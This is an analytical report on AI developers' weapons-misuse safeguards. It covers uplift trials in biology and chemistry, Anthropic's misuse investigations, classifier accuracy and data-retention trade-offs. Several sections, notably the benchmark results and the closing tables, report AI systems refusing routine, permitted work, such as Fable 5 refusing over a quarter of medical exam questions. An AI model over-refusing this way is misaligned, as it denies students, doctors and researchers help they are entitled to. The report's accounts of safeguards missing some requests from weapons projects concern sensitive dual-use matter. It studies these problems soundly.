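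The principle of consistency applies fairly well to models that run on a developer's own computers, where staff can check whether a request fits its stated purpose. Staff can't check requests to a model that people download and run themselves, so the developer would have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before publishing it.

Thresholds based on quantity do not work for knowledge, and developers cannot assume that a control that misses some requests still reduces harm roughly in proportion to what it stops, because one missed answer can give away a fact for good. They can therefore expect more from restricting troubleshooting and other advice that a weapon-maker would need repeatedly.

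## How much partial answers help someone build a weapon

Anthropic's 2025 rule depended on the assumption that a few answers give little help to someone trying to build a weapon. Researchers have started to measure how much models help, mostly in biology and mostly by letting people ask unlimited questions.

### Questions, tasks and laboratory trials

The cheapest method is to test the model alone. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research, and many of its questions depend on an image. Experts average 22% on it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56%. Developers can rerun the same questions on every new model. The score measures the model's knowledge, but not whether a person could use that knowledge.

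Scores also depend on how realistic the questions are. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder version of an older set of biology research tasks, in which models must give written answers and work from papers and files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, similarly reports that in microscopy, agents that answered questions well did not reliably do well at laboratory work.

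Measuring uplift requires human participants. Researchers give the same tasks to some people with a model and others without one, then compare the results. When the tasks are on a computer, this shows whether people can get good answers from a model and recognise them. Laboratory trials make the same comparison using real equipment and harmless tasks that resemble steps in dangerous work. Of these methods, only laboratory trials show whether the advice works in practice. They are also slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and newer models are usually released before the results are published.

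### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

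Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large increase of about three and a half times. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the percentage of right answers.

On the virology test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they often scored lower than the models alone, probably because some of them rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

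About 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The figure is worrying, but the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic released under its 2025 protections, so the result is very weak evidence of how well those protections worked.

### Novices at the bench

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, working with a harmless virus on five tasks that together stood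 in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

The main measure was whether someone finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The other results slightly favored the group with models. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with models also did so about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps in the later tasks, a larger share of the model group succeeded. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was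 0.74 to 2.6, so models could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That is a fair reading, but the trial does not show that models don't help.

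*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few participants, chance could explain this result. If ChatGPT had no effect and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers call the trial a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

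### Skill that instructions do not convey

One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and find hard to write down. A beginner can read what healthy cells look like and still not recognise them under a microscope. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person. In early sessions at Los Alamos, an AI system that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

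Hong and colleagues similarly found that both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what someone's hands are doing. Between the second week and the eighth, the group with models lost some faith in them, while the group without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

But a lack of tacit skill can't fully explain the disappointing lab results. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA involves more desk work, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices did not know enough to notice. Some of the shortfall therefore came from wrong answers, which are easier to fix than a lack of hands-on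 skill.

Models have probably improved at this since the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 could produce quite different results.

People who favour tighter restrictions also point out that a model can help with practical skill by troubleshooting. A user can describe a failed experiment or send a photograph and ask what went wrong, as a student would ask a supervisor. In the large trial, 60% of the participants who had access to models uploaded images. The virology test measures much the same troubleshooting ability, and models now score far higher on it than most experts.

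Anthropic's own testers were less impressed with Mythos 5. Biologists found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. Chemists found that it stated invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up, and they could tell them apart only by working them out again. Trained chemists can do that but beginners usually can't, so a model's troubleshooting may be more useful to people who already have some skill. Neither laboratory trial could test this, because both recruited novices.

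### Unlimited help against a few answers

All of these studies compare full access to a model with no access. Participants in the large trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the eight weeks. Anthropic's 2025 estimate for a weapons project was dozens of prompts. The trial split the work into separate tasks, so in one sense it measured help with components, but participants could use the model at every stage of every task.

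Anyone with unlimited access can choose to ask five questions and stop, so a few answers should rarely help more than unlimited access does. If unlimited access gave novices in the trial only modest help with lab work, a few answers from the same models probably gave them no more. This is reasonable evidence against withholding textbook facts from beginners, but only if the effect really was modest, which the trial could not firmly establish. The argument also doesn't apply to work on a computer, where unlimited access helped a great deal and nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the first few answers.

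In the model group, some participants barely used the models and others used them constantly, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The first few answers may have provided most of the benefit, or people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide the benefit of asking. The data can't separate these explanations because participants chose how much to ask.

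The closest thing to a test of partial help comes from one long virology task in the computer study, for which Zhang and colleagues gave every human participant the research paper that the task was based on. People without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, a difference too small to mean anything, although models had helped on the seven other sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that models would have helped people find the right source, which they no longer needed to do once they had the paper.

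Opponents of component restrictions can cite this result as evidence that the model added nothing once people had a published paper. Supporters can reply that one well-chosen paper may have been most of what people needed, in which case a model that identifies it in a single answer gives valuable partial help. The researchers had no comparison group without the paper, so the result cannot settle the disagreement. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this task is not a sound basis for policy.

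A better trial could add two groups to the ones with full access and no access. One would be limited to ten questions, and the other would use a model that explains general principles but does not troubleshoot. The second group would test the line that OpenAI's 2025 policy draws for the public. The trial would be expensive, and it would need easier tasks or many more than 153 people, because differences between four groups would be very hard to detect if only one person in twenty finished.

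### Developers' assessments of their own models

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as a significant help to people with basic technical training, though it said this was "difficult to say with full confidence". Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give specific, usable information relevant to such weapons, enough to save even experts substantial time.

This does not contradict the large laboratory trial, because the two measured different things. Mythos 5 was about a year newer than the models in the trial. Its testers, many of whom had doctorates, wrote plans for other experts to grade, whereas Hong's students had to make something work. Anthropic was also deciding whether to take precautions, which requires less evidence than showing that uplift has occurred.

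*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) came to the opposite conclusion about a different model, judging that Beam adds no important help with biological weapons beyond what open-weight models already give. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that a coding model did no better on chemical and biological tests than comparable open models.

Anthropic's 2025 analysis used a much lower baseline, the tools people had in 2023. A model could add a lot to those tools but nothing to today's open-weight models, so two developers using different baselines could test equally capable models and disagree about whether they give uplift. Today's open-weight models are the sensible baseline for deciding whether a refusal will achieve anything, but that baseline rises with every open release. A series of developers could each add almost nothing to the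 previous model while the help available to a weapon-maker kept growing.

Evidence from actual misuse doesn't settle the question either. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

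### What is known about chemistry

Neither laboratory trial involved making a chemical. The fullest official account of AI and chemical weapons is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March by a working group that advises the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group's 15 members spent a year on the subject and heard 26 presentations.

The working group also treats tacit knowledge as a barrier. It says making a chemical weapon used to require precursors, specialised equipment and a lot of experience in troubleshooting, improving a process and producing larger amounts. It concludes that AI can now do some of the planning, which saves time and lowers the technical barrier. Much of this concerns specialised chemistry software, not chatbots. Some of that software is available to anyone without an identity check, and a chatbot's refusal has no effect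 on it.

Automated laboratories could have a larger effect on how much partial answers help. In a "cloud laboratory", a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment at the company's site. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software also chooses what to try next. The OPCW group warns that such systems could reduce the need for hands-on skill, though they are still found mostly in advanced research settings. If they spread, a correct written plan will be more useful to someone with no laboratory experience, and the 2025 trial results will be a less reliable guide. But the company running the laboratory would receive the instructions and could refuse them, a check that doesn't exist when someone works in a garage.

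The group reviewed published research and expert evidence but did not run its own uplift trial. It can therefore describe what the tools make possible, but not how much further a person would get with them.

The newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that AI developers hardly measure how much partial answers help someone build a weapon. It says they test biology in detail and assume chemistry is similar enough, and that their chemical tests mostly cover whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry. The article presents this partly as the OPCW's view, which is doubtful because the commentary it cites for the point dates from November 2025, four months before the OPCW report came out. Much of the article is about a separate issue, the lack of tests of whether AI can help investigators find a secret weapons programme.

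The basic complaint is sound, though, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Meta's report on its coding model has a combined chemical and biological evaluation that concentrates on biological agents. The Beam report measures chemical knowledge with a public multiple-choice test and states that a high score does not demonstrate the ability to make chemical weapons. There are exceptions, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in both fields, and Anthropic's trial with ten chemists, but both tested written work.

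Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey in which more than 100 national security experts ranked pandemic-capable biology, not chemical attacks, as the top concern. Developers share that concern, so they test biology first, but a result from biology doesn't necessarily hold for chemistry.

There are hints that AI help with chemistry differs from AI help with biology. Anthropic's expert chemistry testers rated the help they got from Mythos 5 at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating from its biology testers. The comparison is rough because different people judged different tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that biology shows the worst case. But the model could not solve problems of scale that came up in the chemistry tests, and a chemical, unlike a virus, doesn't multiply by itself. A developer that bases its chemistry rules on biology studies could therefore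 be too strict or too lenient. A randomised trial with a harmless chemical process would be the obvious way to find out.

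## Whether a provider can recognise a weapons project from its parts

A rule against end-to-end assistance works only if the provider, the company that runs the model, can recognise a weapons project as it develops. People can seek the parts of a project separately and from several sources, so a provider may receive requests for only some of them and have to infer the project from those.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes what the company believes is the first evidence any private company has shared of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. Anthropic could identify research programmes that worried it, but it could not tell whether anyone meant to turn them into weapons.

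### What a provider can see

A live filter checks one request, or at most the conversation so far. That is enough when someone openly asks for a weapon, but much less useful against someone like the Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's report, who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic concedes that these requests seemed "individually mundane".

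An account's history shows more, but it can mix several people's projects or contain only part of one. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A group writing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

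A provider rarely knows what people ask other companies' models. Anthropic shares its findings with other developers after an investigation, but by then their models may already have answered. In one of the biology cases, requests that Claude refused went to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not reveal which model it was or whether it answered.

Even a partial history can change the odds a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten million is building a weapon, and that a reviewer finds ten clues in an account, each twice as likely to come from a weapon-maker as from an ordinary researcher. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about one in 10,000. That might justify a closer look, but nearly everyone who fits the pattern would still be innocent. Real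 clues also overlap, because anyone who studies a dangerous virus will ask many questions about it, so together they raise the odds by less. One strong fact from outside the chat, such as a link to a known weapons programme, could raise the odds more than all ten clues. If such a fact were a thousand times as likely to be true of a weapon-maker as of an ordinary researcher, it would raise the probability from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

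Anthropic recognised several conventional weapons projects. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Missile guidance is much easier to recognise as weapons work than virology is.

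### Five cases from biology

The biology cases involved older or less capable models than Fable and Mythos.

| Research | Who was asking | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform for dozens of life scientists; the work was planned at a military institute | Blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit the project's research documents |
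| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | Let Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins as a source of painkillers and other medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Largely let the work proceed |
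| Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | A researcher in a national programme | Largely let the work proceed |

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

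The people in the five cases were working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries partly because identifying them could put them at risk. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He was still concerned that a military institution was doing such work.

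Outside experts disagreed about the same cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before its release, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic established. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the evidence could not show what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens were current public health threats, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases.

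To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, who funded the work, what the institution was connected to, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. Very little of this appears in a chat. The scientists tried to hide, which could point to a secret programme, but Koblentz thought they might just have wanted the best tools for their careers.

These scientists stood out in large part because of their location and affiliation. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, in every case Anthropic suspected government or military ties in a banned country, deliberate concealment, or both. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist doing the same toxin research openly in Boston would not have broken those rules, and Anthropic might never have looked into the work.

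### How each side can use these cases

Someone who favours restricting component knowledge will probably point to the orthopoxvirus application, for which Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in about an hour. That leaves a provider little time to notice a pattern. The bird flu case also suggests that restrictions can reduce uplift even when the user stays with the provider. The researcher ended up with weak models, which Anthropic judged gave limited, mostly clerical help.

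But the bird flu case involved the older, narrower classifiers, so supporters of a narrow rule can also cite that success. A wider rule might have stopped the venom and toxin research, and any painkillers it led to. The cases also provide almost no evidence of how well Fable's broader restrictions work. None of them involved Fable, but four of the five came to light in May, before anyone could use it.

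The narrow policy looks reasonable if most of the 35 research efforts were ordinary science, since a broad rule would have hindered all of them. But Anthropic examined the bird flu researcher's exchanges in detail and still could not establish a harmful purpose. If a full investigation can't identify a weapons project, a rule that restricts only identified projects will seldom stop an expert. I think this is the most serious evidence against relying on the narrow policy alone for skilled users. It matters less for beginners, who may reveal their intent. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice is often a sign that someone is not very sophisticated.

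Unlike either camp, Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical dual-use areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would give a provider some of the context Koblentz wanted.

They would not establish intent, though. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a "credible institutional context". Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them what the work was for. A scientist in that position could prove their identity, describe their purpose honestly and still be contributing to a weapon. To catch this, the provider would have to judge the institution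 and perhaps its government, as export officials do.

The cases also give some support to Anthropic's earlier argument that serious actors can disguise dangerous work as research, because they show scientists concealing things from an AI company. One scientist asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. But hiding a location or an ingredient is weaker evidence than hiding a weapon would be, and there is still no confirmed case in biology of someone disguising dangerous work as research.

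### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

Real cases make poor tests because nobody knows the right answer. In July 2026, researchers avoided this problem with a benchmark for AI agents that carry out biological research. Its 61 routine tasks are legitimate analyses adapted from published papers. Its 46 hazardous tasks are fictional projects that look like real research but contain a hidden danger. A system that understood the biology should complete the routine tasks and refuse the hazardous ones.

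The researchers tested 16 systems, each combining a model with the software that lets it act. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many systems refused legitimate work at least as often as they refused the hidden hazards.

That is a very poor result, because a system that refuses both kinds of task at the same rate is no better at telling them apart than one that refuses at random. Making such a system stricter would block more hazardous tasks, but it would also block about the same share of honest work.

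The refusals came most often from the providers' filters, which acted before the agent began reasoning about the task. Models that had room to reason showed some potential to identify more of the real threats. This makes sense, because a filter can detect from the opening request that the task involves a dangerous virus, but identifying what is wrong with the task may require following the analysis. However, a model that starts work before deciding whether to refuse may produce something useful to an attacker before it detects the problem.

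The benchmark is deliberately hard, and its 46 invented scenarios cannot represent everything a weapon-maker might ask. It also tests each task separately. A provider might do better if it saw one user attempt several of them, but the benchmark does not measure this.

### A nuclear classifier with no false alarms

A classifier for nuclear weapons did far better in testing. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list so that sharing it would not reveal classified information.

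Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

If every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the classifier missed 5.2% of those, then an overall error rate of 3.8% means that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are very rare in real traffic. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a perfect score on 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag almost 40,000 of every million harmless conversations.

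When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. This is a small example of how looking across conversations can correct a judgement about one. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

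The nuclear and biological results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic describes its artificial nuclear prompts as clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, whereas the biology researchers tried to hide the danger. Still, the nuclear project shows what a provider can gain from a government agency that knows what a weapons project looks like. A similar list might help in chemistry, where international inspectors have decades of experience, though the classifier would have to distinguish weapons work from the ordinary work of a huge civilian industry.

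### When the user admits to a terrorist purpose

A weapons project should be easiest to recognise when the user announces it. In July 2026 the head of a counter-terrorism organisation argued, in a journal on terrorism, that hardly anyone tests whether models refuse even then. Governments and companies measure what a model can do, but that does not show whether it will help someone who says the request is for a terrorist plot.

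The organisation ran a pilot with 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Each test was a single question. The testers made the same requests while stating a harmful purpose, giving no purpose, or claiming to be researchers. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they claimed to be researchers. In about 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

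The difference between 17% and 42% shows that stated purpose greatly affects how these models respond, even when the technical content is the same. A developer using a purpose-based rule partly wants this, since a real researcher should get more help, but anyone willing to lie about their purpose can get that help too.

The 17% is harder to defend, because a model that helps someone who has just described a terrorist aim fails under every policy considered so far, including the narrowest. But the average covers many kinds of model, including two that third parties had altered to remove their safety training, and the requests went well beyond chemical and biological weapons. It therefore doesn't measure how often the leading companies' weapons safeguards fail.

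The author wants specialists in terrorism to build such tests, developers to run them before release, and the results to be public. The tests would score a model's willingness to help separately from the usefulness of its help. This seems worth doing, because the tests are inexpensive and the right answer is rarely in dispute. But they would set only a minimum standard, because they don't address the harder problem of recognising a weapons project when users don't state its purpose. Nobody in Anthropic's five cases announced a plan to hurt people. The pilot's single questions also can't test the author's worry that small amounts of help add up over a long exchange.

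### The privacy cost of a longer view

To follow a project over time, a provider has to store conversations or have software monitor them as they happen. Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for at least 30 days, and automated systems check it by default, according to the company's help page *Covered Models*. If those systems flag a conversation as breaking Anthropic's rules, the company may keep the conversation for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

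Keeping flagged material for longer is a sensible compromise, but it works badly for the projects that are hardest to detect. A harmless-looking question raises no flag, so the provider deletes it after a month, before seeing the later question that would have made it look suspicious. Keeping everything for a year would help with slow projects, but the provider would then hold about twelve times as much material, nearly all of it from innocent people.

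Many businesses already object to 30-day data retention. Some had used earlier models under zero data retention, meaning the provider stores nothing after answering. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic's admission that its policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected to lose business, especially if its competitors did not adopt the same policy.

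In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, and that its existing zero-retention safeguards judge each interaction separately. It proposed a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across related interactions without storing their content at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, and that the company was testing it with early customers.

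If this works, it would remove much of the risk that staff read a customer's research or that thieves steal it. But software would still have to read every message, and a signal may not be enough to act on. Anthropic's investigators needed the content to discover that a project involved a military institute or belonged to a state programme. With only a signal, they would have known less about the facts Koblentz considers essential, and they might have banned more innocent scientists or fewer suspicious ones.

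The September report also gives scientists a reason to be wary. Anthropic wrote that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value, and it shares intelligence with authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. Sharing it may well help prevent an attack, but most of the 35 research efforts Anthropic found were ordinary science, and the researchers probably did not expect an American company to examine their work for signs of a weapons programme. A chemist with an unpublished discovery might reasonably choose a weaker model that nobody monitors.

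Anthropic has promised businesses customer-controlled storage as part of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This suits a drug company that worries about leaks, but it offers less protection when the customer is hiding something, as the operator of the chikungunya platform was.

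## What restrictions cost chemists, students and researchers

Governments have restricted medicines, chemicals and germs for decades, and these restrictions have burdened lawful users in ways officials did not always foresee. That record is useful for interpreting the newer evidence on AI refusals.

### The cold remedy that did not work

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but people also used it to make methamphetamine. After many states limited its sale, the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 put it behind the counter nationwide, with purchase limits and identity checks. Manufacturers responded by selling versions of their cold remedies with phenylephrine, which customers could still take off the shelf themselves. In RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use*, the manufacturers' trade group points out that phenylephrine is the only oral decongestant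 sold without such restrictions.

Phenylephrine tablets seem to do nothing for a blocked nose. Less than 1% of an oral dose reaches the body in an active form, according to *Efficacy of Oral Phenylephrine as a Nasal Decongestant* (2023), a briefing by the FDA, the US drug regulator. A manufacturer had already compared phenylephrine with pseudoephedrine by 2007. The FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* (2024) reports that a dose of phenylephrine worked no better than a placebo in that comparison, while a dose of pseudoephedrine relieved congestion.

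FDA's outside advisers saw those results in 2007 and asked for more trials, because the older evidence was mixed and came from fewer than 200 people. Three large trials followed. In September 2023 the advisers voted unanimously that the data did not show the standard oral dose to be effective, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*. FDA proposed removing the ingredient from oral decongestants in November 2024. In July 2026, Richman (2026) still called the process "glacial" in *Should DayQuil be legal?*. FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* tells consumers that shops may sell the products until the agency issues a final order. The order would take effect a year after publication, so even if FDA issued it promptly, the tablets would stay on sale until late 2027.

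The sales limits on pseudoephedrine pushed millions of people towards phenylephrine, a substitute with weak evidence behind it, and 17 years passed before FDA advisers rejected it. An FDA panel had accepted phenylephrine in 1976, and anyone willing to ask a pharmacist could still buy pseudoephedrine. The advisers raised no safety concerns, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA Clarifies Results of Recent Advisory Committee Meeting on Oral Phenylephrine*, so most people only lost a few dollars and stayed congested. AI developers also send people to a substitute when they use fallback to a weaker model, so they need to know how well that model does the job.

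### Rules for dangerous germs

Select agents are the germs and toxins that US law controls most tightly. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories holding them to register and their staff to pass background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined the published research on anthrax and Ebola for signs of harm from these rules.

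The study found that research on both select agents grew by most measures after 2002. More scientists published more papers, and more institutions worked together. However, papers per million dollars of research funding fell sharply, so each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before. Scientists also left the field faster, which did not happen among researchers studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common germ that is not a select agent.

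The rules probably don't explain the whole increase. The government was also spending heavily on biodefence at the time, and a fast-growing field has to build laboratories and train people before it publishes much. Still, anyone who counted only papers would have concluded that the rules hadn't hindered research. AI developers could make the same mistake by looking only at how many scientists keep using their models.

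Regulators have eased some of these burdens with exemptions, usually for small amounts. The select-agent rules exempt small quantities of toxin held by a single investigator. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets laboratories make small research quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals without declaring them. The convention's members also found that a 30-day notice period was delaying tiny shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for diagnostic tests. In 1999 they let senders give notice at the time of shipment instead.

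Other exemptions depend on the buyer's job. Under the EU's explosives rules, a chemistry teacher ordering for a school counts as a professional user, but a retired teacher running experiments at home is a member of the public and may need a licence that some countries don't issue.

A restriction on facts can't include an exemption for small quantities. An AI developer can exempt people by occupation or employer, but this again excludes the retired teacher.

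### How a small rate becomes thousands of blocked questions

Anthropic's classifiers have become much less intrusive on average. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% for the 2026 system, which they tested by having it flag conversations without blocking them. Both systems screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than Fable 5's classifier had at launch.

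Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model 10 million questions, 10 of them malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones. It would stop nine or ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would also block about 38,000 harmless questions, or some 4,000 for every malicious one it stopped. At 0.05%, it would block about 5,000, or roughly 500 for every malicious one, so almost everyone it blocked would still be innocent.

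An average over all traffic also hides who these people are. Most users ask about recipes, emails or computer code, which contain nothing a weapons classifier should flag. Continuing the invented example, suppose chemists and biologists send 1% of the questions but half of the 5,000 blocked ones. Then 2.5% of their questions (2,500 of 100,000) would be blocked, compared with about one in 4,000 for everyone else, and the developer could still truthfully report an overall rate of 0.05%. A chemist who asked 40 questions a day would be blocked about once a day, while someone else who asked ten a day could go more than a year without a block.

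### The medical questions Fable 5 refused

Anthropic had reported that fewer than 5% of sessions with the launch version of Fable 5 triggered any of the new safeguards, but the model refused more than a quarter of the medical questions it was given in a July test. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), which counted refusals separately from wrong answers, found that it refused 1,945 of 6,845 questions from eight medical tests. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused hardly any.

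All the refusals came from six of the tests:

| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, when it answered | Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Specialist exam questions, text | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| Specialist exam questions, with images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| Tissue images | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
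| Rare-disease diagnosis | 99.4% | Only six answers scored | 27.4% (first guess) |

Medical students would have noticed the refusals most when studying basic science. Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, accounted for 92.3% of the refusals on licensing questions but only 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. The student who asked why a class of pesticides is poisonous is studying this kind of material.

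The refusals in the rare-disease test are harder to explain. The researchers listed a patient's symptoms and asked for ten possible diagnoses, and Fable 5 refused in 1,115 of 1,122 cases. A plainer request, without the statement that the model was assisting a specialist physician, got answers in only 104 of the refused cases. Fable 5 still refused nearly every case in a group dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders of childhood. In another group it refused about half, and the cases it answered were almost all autoimmune diseases of adults. The paper attributes these group figures to the original wording, but the counts match the second attempt. Fable 5 also answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third.

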